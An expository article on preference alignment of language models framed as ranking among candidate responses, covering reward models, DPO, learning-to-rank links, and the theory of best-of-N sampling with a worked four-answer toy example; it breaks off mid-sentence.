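# Preference alignment of language models as ranking among candidate responses

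## How responses are produced and preferences recorded

Preference alignment is a stage in the training of language models. Developers show a judge, human or machine, several responses to the same prompt, record which ones the judge prefers, and use these preferences to train the model to give more responses like the preferred ones. The stage follows pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. People can generally tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert (2025) counts this among the core reasons preference data works so well in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

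Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave an influential early demonstration in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, on rankings by about 40 contractors and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have the judge pick the best of several responses each time someone uses it (best-of-N). Both methods require different responses to the same prompt, called candidates, and some record of which is better.

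### A probability for every response

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the first token has probability 0.5, the second has probability 0.8 given the first, and the third has probability 0.9 given the first two, the three-token response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 and form the model's output distribution. A model viewed as a distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

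Real responses have tiny probabilities. In the annotation data from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), the preferred response averaged 142 words. A model that gave each word a probability of 0.9 would give the whole response a probability of about three in ten million. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the word probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The probability of a response is little use on its own, and the methods below mostly use the ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same response.

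To produce a response, a program runs the model, draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and appends it to the text so far. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end. Several runs on the same prompt usually give different responses, which form a candidate pool.

Temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature $T$, the program raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T = 1$, it draws from the model's own distribution. At $T = 0.7$, token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.88 and 0.12. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token and every run returns the same response, so there are no differing candidates to compare. In *LiPO*, a study of training on ranked lists, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) drew eight responses per prompt at temperature 0.7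 and limited each draw to the 40 most likely tokens. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) used the same temperature and token limit. These settings produce candidates from a somewhat narrower distribution than the model's own, and the standard formulas don't account for the difference.

### Four answers to one question

These quantities are simple enough to follow by hand in a toy model that can give only four answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?"

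| Answer | Text | Character | Reference probability | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Air scatters blue light far more than red, so blue reaches us from the whole sky." | clear and correct | 0.10 | 2 |
| B | The same, with "much" for "far" | clear and correct | 0.10 | 2 |
| C | "It has to do with sunlight and the atmosphere." | correct but vague | 0.50 | 1 |
| D | "The sky reflects the colour of the sea." | wrong | 0.30 | 0 |

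The probabilities come from the reference model, which is the model before preference training. It explains the matter clearly 20% of the time and gets it wrong 30% of the time. Its average score is 0.9.

### Choices, rankings and ratings

The simplest record of a preference is a choice between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second response. Training uses the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one from each such comparison.

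Annotators can also rank a whole list of responses. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings of four to nine responses per prompt to speed up collection. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so a list of four gives six and a list of nine gives 36. According to Liu, Qin and colleagues, annotators rank lists because they then have to read the prompt only once.

Ranking four responses together takes less reading than comparing them in pairs, and rough arithmetic suggests that most of the saving comes from not rereading the responses. In the 1,000 items that de Langis and colleagues studied, prompts averaged 84 words and responses about 136. At those lengths, comparing four responses in six separate pairs would mean reading about 2,136 words, while ranking them together would mean reading about 628. Of the 1,508 words saved, 1,088 are repeated responses and 420 are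 repeated prompts.

The saving in practice is probably less than that. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text and tracked the mouse that annotators used to uncover it. Even with only two responses on the screen, annotators went back to a section they had left in 54% of trials, and with nine responses there is more to go back to. The six pairs from a ranking of four responses also carry less information than six independent judgements, because four responses have 24 possible orders, while six independent choices have 64 possible outcomes. Because of this overlap, Ouyang and colleagues' model overfitted within a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

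Ordering options adds to the cost of reading them. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) estimated this cost from the time that 408 crowd workers spent on questions about hotels, each described by four attributes. Asking for the best of ten hotels cost about 2.9 US cents on the fitted cost line, and asking for all ten in order cost about 4.0 cents. The full ranking added little because people had already looked at the options. The figures will not carry over to model responses, since paragraphs of text are harder to hold in mind than a price and a star rating, but ranking the rest may still add little once people have read the responses.

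A ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another, so many annotation forms also ask for the strength of the preference. Lambert describes a five-point scale, which runs from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) lists more elaborate designs, including a slider from −1 to 1 and a method in which annotators sort responses into tiers and state the distances between them. Most teams then discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. Some products record only a pointwise score for a single response, such as a thumbs up or down or a rating from 1 to 5, and the person giving it may never have seen an alternative.

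Many teams now use a model as the judge. Liu, Qin and colleagues had a model compare every pair among the eight responses to a prompt, and labelled each response with its average chance of winning. For one dataset, *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* added six sampled responses to the two already there and used a reward model to score all eight. Such a ranking is a sorted list of pointwise scores, but in the training file it looks the same as one that a person made by comparing the responses with each other.

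Both human and AI judges produce conflicting preference records. The labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study in this line, reports significant disagreement even among labellers who understood the task alike, and highlights pairs of similar outputs as having no clear right answer. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) identifies further problems with longer lists: ties, inconsistent rankings from AI judges, and Condorcet cycles, in which a first response beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

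### From comparisons to a reward

Training needs a model of such noisy judgements. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a number $r(x, y)$, its reward, and lets the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

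If the quality scores in the toy example are used as rewards, a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.5, A to C with probability 0.73, and A to D with probability 0.88. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single score, so it can rank responses from worst to best but cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Bradley-Terry reward models on cyclic preferences and found that they did about as well as random guessing.

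The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks a winner from the whole list with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest in the same way, and continues to the end. If $y_{(1)}$ is the response in first place and $y_{(K)}$ the one in last,

$$P\big(y_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(K)} \mid x\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_{(j)})}}.$$

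In the toy example the values of $e^r$ are 7.39, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The order A, B, C, D has probability 0.399 × 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.194. The order B, A, C, D has the same probability, so the sensible ranking, with the two clear answers first in either order and then C and D, occurs only 39% of the time. For two responses the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Both models assume that the odds between two responses stay the same when a third joins the list (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). This assumption is less plausible when some responses are near-copies, as A and B are.

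Nobody observes $r$ directly. Developers estimate it with a reward model, which they usually make from a language model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, that means minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

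where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A reward model that puts the preferred response one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31, and one that puts it a point behind incurs 1.31. With ranked lists, Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs. The developers of Starling, an early open model that Lambert discusses, used the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability instead, and other ranking losses exist.

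How well a reward model can predict people's choices depends partly on how often people agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the judgements of four groups at a time. The models matched the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicts a labeller's choice roughly as well as a second labeller would.

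### High reward close to the reference model

A policy that chased reward alone would soon leave the region where the reward model is accurate, and could collapse onto one high-scoring response. The standard objective therefore charges a price for distance from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

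The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. In training, developers also average both terms over many prompts.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

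The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to 1. The proof combines both terms of the objective into a single average, which equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

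| Answer | Reference | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.236 | 0.366 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.236 | 0.366 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.248 |
| D | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.020 |

At $\beta = 1$ the vague answer C is still the most frequent. It starts out five times as likely as A, and its reward is one point lower, which reduces that ratio by a factor of only 2.7. A policy that always gave answer A would get the full reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference model would be log 10, about 2.30, so its reward minus divergence would be −0.30. The optimal policy reaches 1.14, and the unchanged reference model gets 0.9.

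Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible text. Ouyang and colleagues approached the optimum with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy a little towards the higher-scoring ones.

### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a route that avoids both the sum and the reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

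$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: how far the policy has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model, on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by $\beta$. The second term is out of reach, but it depends only on the prompt and so is the same for every candidate. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels. Now let the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, take the place of $\pi^*$, and write its implicit reward as $\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

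$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) \big),$$

averaged over the dataset. Computing it takes four numbers, the probabilities that two models give to two recorded responses. Training requires no separate reward model and no fresh samples. The cancellation does require that both responses answer the same prompt, because $Z(x)$ differs from one prompt to the next. It works for whole lists under the Plackett-Luce model as well, and Rafailov and colleagues derive that version too, though Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less.

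In the toy example with $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are 0.86 for A and B, −0.14 for C and −1.14 for D. Each is the original score minus 1.14, so the gaps between responses are unchanged. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, and the loss on any pair is log 2, or 0.69. For the pair in which A beats D, the loss falls to 0.13 at the optimal policy. Any other policy that raised the ratio of A's probability to D's by the same factor of 7.4 would have the same loss on this pair, regardless of how it changed the probabilities of B and C.

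## Alignment stated as a ranking task

A search engine scores each document for a query and lists the documents from highest score to lowest. Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that learns such scores from example orderings. In *LiPO*, Liu and colleagues stated preference alignment as a learning-to-rank problem. The prompt is the query, and the candidate responses are the documents. Each response's score is its implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(y)$, the same quantity that DPO compares.

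A judge labels each response, with higher labels for better ones, and training adjusts the policy until the scores $\hat r_\theta$ put the responses in the same order as the labels. On this view, a policy is aligned on a prompt when $\hat r_\theta(y) > \hat r_\theta(y')$ for every pair in which the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. A user normally sees only one response rather than the ranked list.

Other work uses the policy's probability as the score, without dividing by the reference model's. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) describes alignment as matching the model's probability ranking of several responses to the ranking people give them. The two scores can produce different orders. In the toy example at $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy rank the clear answers A and B first, the vague answer C next and the wrong answer D last, as the judge would.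 The policy's probabilities still rank C first, and A overtakes it only when $\beta$ falls below 1/log 5, or about 0.62.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* proves a general result of this form for its training method. At the optimum, the implicit rewards never reverse the judge's order. The probabilities are guaranteed to follow that order only if $\beta$ is small enough to overcome the reference model's bias towards worse responses. That bias can be large in long texts. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a response 50 words longer than its rival starts out about 190 times less likely, and a one-point advantage in reward outweighs this only when $\beta$ is below 0.19.

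The difference affects how researchers measure success. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. The toy policy at $\beta = 1$ orders all five unequal pairs correctly by implicit reward, but its ranking accuracy is only 60%. The two orders can therefore differ, although *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, treats them as equivalent for the vast majority of such methods.

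### Selecting, re-ranking, training and generating

Discussions of ranking often run together four operations that place different demands on a judge.

Selecting means returning one candidate from a pool and discarding the rest, as best-of-N does, so only the top place in the ranking matters. If the correct order is A, C, D, a judge that ranks them A, D, C still selects the right candidate.

Re-ranking means putting the whole pool in a new order, which is useful when the list will be used further, such as to supply good and bad examples for training. A change that improves selection can leave the rest of the order no better. Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues reported a small example in 1991, in *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses*. Their speech recogniser listed the 20 most likely transcriptions of each sentence, then they rescored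 the list with the same recogniser. The correct transcription ranked first for 75.7% of sentences, up from 71.3%, but its average position worsened from 1.73 to 1.75.

Training changes the policy so that its own probabilities or implicit rewards give the order of the candidate responses. After training, the policy can answer without a pool of candidates or a judge.

A language model generates a response by sampling from its output distribution, so the sizes of the probabilities matter as well as their order. Suppose one policy gives answers A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.26, 0.255, 0.25 and 0.235, and another gives them 0.5, 0.48, 0.015 and 0.005. Both policies rank the answers identically, but the first gives the wrong answer, D, almost a quarter of the time, while the second gives it an average of once in 200 draws.

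In *Language Ranker*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) separated selection from generation by leaving the language model unchanged and training an add-on to choose among ten sampled responses. The add-on has fewer than half a million parameters and uses the model's internal activations for the prompt and each response. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the first sample solved 25.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the add-on's choice solved 46.3%. A reward model built on all eight billion parameters reached 45.1%. The add-on's gain came entirely from selection, since the language model's single-sample accuracy did not change.

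### From speech recognition to language models

Re-ranking began as a way to save computation. A fast speech recogniser listed the N most likely sentences, and a system too slow to run on every possible sentence rescored only those. Ostendorf and colleagues used a list of 20 because it contained the correct sentence 98% of the time. Combining the scores of two recognisers raised the share of correct top choices to 79.3%.

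A few years later, in *Combining Knowledge Sources to Reorder N-Best Speech Hypothesis Lists*, Rayner, Carter and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a judge could achieve on 1,001 spoken requests for air travel information. The recogniser's first choice was wrong 33.7% of the time. A perfect judge of its ten best guesses would still have been wrong 15.8% of the time, because those lists did not contain the correct sentence. Their judge, which combined the recogniser's score with grammatical and other linguistic evidence, was wrong 29.9% of the time, achieving about a fifth of the possible improvement. When they also accepted harmless variants, such as "all of the" for "all the", the error rate fell from 28.8% to 22.8%, against a best possible 14.0%. Accepting these variants therefore roughly doubled the judge's share of the possible improvement, to about two fifths.

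Selection methods still fall short of the best choices available in a candidate pool. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), a system description from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports re-ranking 17 candidates across several speech tasks. Perfect choices would have cut the word error rate in transcription by 32.1 points. Choosing by likelihood cut it by 24.9 points but seriously worsened question answering and summarisation. A compromise between likelihood and a more conservative method cut the error rate by 19.3 points but still lowered question answering performance by 2.9 points.

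Machine translation brought a new difficulty because a sentence can have many good translations. In *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004) worked with lists of 1,000 translations per sentence and observed that some good translations far down a list may differ greatly from the one at the top. They also saw little point in learning whether the translation ranked 100th was better than the one ranked 101st, so one of their algorithms ignored such small differences in rank during training. Ranks were meaningful only among translations of the same sentence, so they compared only those in training, much as DPO compares only responses to the same prompt.

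All these systems left the generator unchanged and added a separate ranker. The alternative was to train the generator itself to rank candidates correctly. *Top-Rank Enhanced Listwise Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (2017) did this with listwise methods from information retrieval, and noted that almost all earlier listwise work in translation had focused on re-ranking fixed lists.

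Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, did the same for neural models that write summaries and answer questions. Their diagnosis was that training data usually contain a single target text per input, so a model learns that the target is likely but gets no practice in comparing plausible alternatives. One symptom was that output often got worse when a search considered more candidates. Their remedy, related to an earlier summarisation method called BRIO, was to generate several candidates, measure how similar each was to the target text, and continue training with a loss such as

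$$\max\big(0,\; m - \log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)\big),$$

where $y_+$ is the more similar candidate. The loss is zero once the log-probability of $y_+$ exceeds that of $y_-$ by the margin $m$. On four summarisation datasets this loss raised an average score for word overlap with reference summaries by 4.3%. The calibrated model needed no separate re-ranker, although its notion of quality was still similarity to one reference text.

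*RRHF* (2023) introduced human preferences to ranking-based training. It ranked responses from the model itself, other models and human experts, and trained the model so that its log-probabilities agreed with the ranking. In 2024, Liu and colleagues explicitly linked alignment to learning to rank and showed that several existing alignment methods, including DPO, amount to training with known ranking losses.

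### A language model as a search engine

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison from the training loss to the whole search pipeline. Search systems usually use a fast retriever to pick out promising documents from the whole collection, then a slower re-ranker to examine each one together with the query and put them in order.

| In search | In a language model |
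|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document collection | All possible responses |
| Retriever | Language model |
| Re-ranker | Reward model |
| Training the retriever on known good documents | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Training the retriever on the re-ranker's judgements | Preference optimisation |

In retrieval terms, best-of-N is retrieval followed by re-ranking. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, is retrieval alone. Majority voting replaces the reward model with a count of how often each answer occurs. Asking a model to revise its response corresponds to rewriting the query and searching again.

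The mapping also gives language models a measure from retrieval, recall at N. In retrieval, it is the share of queries for which the first N documents include a suitable one. For a language model, it is the share of prompts for which N samples include a correct response. Jin and colleagues measured it for Mistral 7B, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics. Before supervised fine-tuning, greedy decoding solved 46.6% of the problems, while 100 samples included a correct answer for 94.8% of them. Supervised fine-tuning raised the two figures to 76.8% and 97.4%, and DPO then raised them to 79.9% and 98.3%. On a harder set of problems, DPO added 1.7 points to greedy accuracy and 0.7 to recall at 100. In both cases, DPO improved the model's single answer more than it widened the range of problems the model could solve, though recall on the easier set was already close to 100%.

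In each round of the training method LarPO, the policy generates ten responses per prompt, a reward model ranks them, and a ranking loss trains the policy on responses from the top and bottom of the list. Responses from earlier rounds stay in the candidate pool. Starting from Mistral 7B, the best version reached a length-adjusted win rate of 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, against 18.9% for repeated rounds of DPO with the same reward model. This gap can't be attributed to the ranking loss alone, because the DPO runs had only two responses per prompt. Keeping the responses from all earlier rounds evidently helps even without the ranking loss, since it raised the unadjusted win rate from 66.6% to 72.5% in a separate test on another model with an ordinary pairwise loss.

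The analogy is looser than it looks in the table. A search engine scores existing documents, while a language model builds a response token by token without comparing whole responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Jin and colleagues define the retrieved set as the K most probable responses, but ordinary sampling draws responses at random and can repeat them. For example, four draws from the toy reference model contain the vague answer C twice on average, whereas a retriever asked for four documents returns four different ones.

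Jin and colleagues also note that a re-ranker in search measures much the same relevance as the retriever, only more finely, whereas a reward model may carry information about style or safety that was absent from the language model's earlier training. Preference optimisation can therefore teach the model something new about what people want.

### The argument in five premises

The case for aligning a model by ranking its responses rests on five premises:

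1. Good responses are already within the model's reach.
2. The candidates are distinct alternatives.
3. Judges can order them consistently.
4. An order learned on a few candidates extends to responses never listed.
5. A better order yields better output.

A person who picks the best of several responses relies only on reach, distinctness and consistent judgement about which one is best. If a reward model picks instead, it must also work on responses that were not in its training data. Training the policy requires all five conditions.

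*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes inference-time alignment as extracting a high-quality response from the base model's distribution. This fails if the distribution gives good responses almost no probability, a problem known as poor coverage. The toy reference model gives a clear answer 20% of the time, so four samples include at least one 59% of the time. If good responses had a probability of one in 10,000, a hundred samples would include one only about 1% of the time. Training on the model's own samples would have the same problem, because they would rarely include a good response to reward.

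Even a large pool offers no choice if its candidates all say much the same thing. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the best candidates from a language model often differ in wording but mean much the same. If all four candidates are versions of the vague answer C, the winner will be another version of C. A judge who must rank them will order them by trivial differences, and training will treat that order as a preference.

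**Consistency.** *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* assumes that, for each prompt, some utility function gives every response a value and the judge prefers the response with the higher value. No such function exists if preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Nor does one exist for a group whose members have opposite tastes, say for short and for detailed answers, because their pooled judgements will contradict one another even though each member may be consistent. Random mistakes are less serious, since more judgements can average them out.

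**Extension.** A ranking loss depends only on the listed responses, but the policy divides its probability among all possible responses. Suppose the toy model could also give a fifth answer, wrong and almost never sampled, and training used only the pair in which A beats D. The policy could halve the probability of A and cut that of D to about a fifteenth of its original value. The ratio of A to D would rise by a factor of 7.4, as it does at the optimum for $\beta = 1$, so the loss on the pair would be just as low. But this change would free a third of the total probability, and the loss would not prevent it from going to the fifth answer. The premise holds only if what the model learns about listed responses carries over to similar unlisted ones, which depends on the network and the choice of candidates as much as on the loss.

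Ranking accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of a policy's output. Two policies can rank responses identically and still have very different error rates. Training can also raise ranking accuracy by correcting the order of poor responses that the policy would rarely give, which leaves users with the same answers as before. Researchers rely on ranking accuracy during training because comparing new responses is expensive, but *AMaPO* describes it as a predictor of later performance only while the policy stays within a certain KL divergence.

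## Choosing among sampled responses

Best-of-N needs only a language model and a judge. For each prompt, a program follows three steps:

1. Draw N responses independently from the reference model.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that best-of-N sampling has an advantage over training because developers have to update only the reward model when their idea of a good answer changes. But they have to generate and score N responses for every one that a user sees.

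### The distribution of the winner

Best-of-N turns the reference model into a new policy with its own output distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it from the cumulative distribution of rewards. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all N draws do, which has probability $F(y)^N$. It scores strictly lower than $y$ with probability $F^-(y)^N$. If no two responses have the same score, the difference is the probability that $y$ wins:

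$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

If several responses have the same score, the formula gives their total probability. In the toy example, a single draw scores below the clear answers A and B with probability 0.8, and below the vague answer C with probability 0.3. With four samples, A or B is chosen with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, C with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.40, and the wrong answer D with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.01.

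| N | A or B | C | D | Average score | KL divergence | log N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 1.27 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 1.46 | 1.84 |

$F$ and $F^-$ depend only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation, such as doubling every score or replacing 2, 1 and 0 with 100, 1 and 0, leaves the choice unchanged. The optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective can change under such transformations. At $\beta = 1$, it gives a clear answer 47% of the time with the scores 2, 1 and 0, and practically every time with 100, 1 and 0.

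Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that, apart from a correction for repeated draws, best-of-N is the optimal policy for a different reward, $\log F(y)$, with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. In the toy example, this reward is 0 for the clear answers, −0.22 for the vague one and −1.20 for the wrong one. The original scores were evenly spaced, but under this reward the step from wrong to vague is more than four times the step from vague to clear. Best-of-N therefore does more to avoid bad responses than to find excellent ones. At a $\beta$ of about 0.65, the optimal policy for the original scores has the same average score as best-of-4, but it gives the wrong answer 4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for best-of-4. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this stronger avoidance of bad responses, together with insensitivity to the scale of the scores, makes best-of-N more robust to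 a flawed reward model.

### Distance from the reference model

Many papers put the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference model at exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The formula comes from a simple argument. If all scores differ and the same response practically never comes up twice, the quantile $u$ of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and the quantile of the winner has density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over winners,

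$$\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the winner.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. In the toy example, the divergence can never exceed log 5, or 1.61, because a policy that gives only A and B makes each five times as likely as before. The formula gives 3.62 at N = 100 and keeps growing with N. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. If no response is more likely than the 142-word example above, which has a probability of about three in ten million, the error at N = 100 is below 0.01. In tests with Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, the bound was already loose at about 20 samples for short factual questions, such as the capital of France. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore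 make best-of-N look further from the reference model than it is.

As N grows, the divergence increases slowly, while the win rate against the reference model rises quickly. If best-of-N draws N responses and the reference model draws one, the best of the N + 1 responses comes from best-of-N with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for four samples and 94% for 16. This is also an upper bound on the win rate, because ties count as half a win. In the toy example, best-of-4 wins 75% of the time. These win rates are based on the reward model's scores, so they measure how well best-of-N does by those scores.

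A developer who trusts the absolute scores can instead keep sampling until a response reaches a threshold, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. With a threshold of 2, the toy model needs five draws on average and always returns a clear answer, whereas best-of-5 returns one 67% of the time. Rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more than best-of-N for the same computation, but best-of-N has the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Rewind-and-repeat also requires scores that are comparable across prompts, and it never stops sampling if no response can reach the threshold.

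### Coverage

Poor coverage limits best-of-N even with a perfect judge. If each sample is good with probability $p$, a pool of N samples contains no good response with probability $(1-p)^N$. In the toy example the judge makes no mistakes, so best-of-4 fails to give a clear answer only when the pool doesn't contain one. For a 95% chance of at least one good response, N has to be about $3/p$. That means 14 samples when $p$ is 0.2, about 300 when it is 0.01, and about 30,000 when it is 0.0001.

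Average accuracy can hide poor coverage. Suppose a model answers each of two prompts correctly 20% of the time. Four samples per prompt then include a correct answer 59% of the time. If the model instead succeeds 40% of the time on one prompt and never on the other, its average accuracy is the same, but four samples include a correct answer only 44% of the time, and more samples can't raise that above 50%.

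*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* measures coverage relative to a good policy $\pi^*$ that one would like to match:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

A policy that gives A and B half the time each has $C = 0.5/0.1 = 5$. If clear answers had a total probability of one in 10,000, $C$ would be 10,000. The paper proves that poor coverage and an inaccurate reward model compound each other. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model's scores on responses from the reference model. For any method that works by sampling and scoring, there are cases where its average true reward is at least $\frac14 \varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ below that of $\pi^*$, however many samples it draws.

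### When more samples make the choice worse

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and badly wrong about a few rare ones. Suppose the toy model also gives a nonsense answer, E, once in 1,000 draws, with that probability taken from D. E's true quality is 0, but the reward model scores it 3, higher than any other answer. The reward model's mean squared error is still only 0.009, and it misranks fewer than two in every 1,000 pairs of sampled responses. A developer testing it on ordinary samples would find it nearly perfect.

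With four samples, E enters the pool 0.4% of the time and does little harm. With 1,000 samples, it enters 63% of the time and is chosen whenever it does. The average true quality peaks at 1.95 with about 21 samples, then declines, and beyond about 800 samples it is below the unchanged reference model's 0.9. This decline in true quality while the average reward model score keeps rising is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

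For best-of-N, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* bounds the shortfall in average true reward, up to constant factors, by

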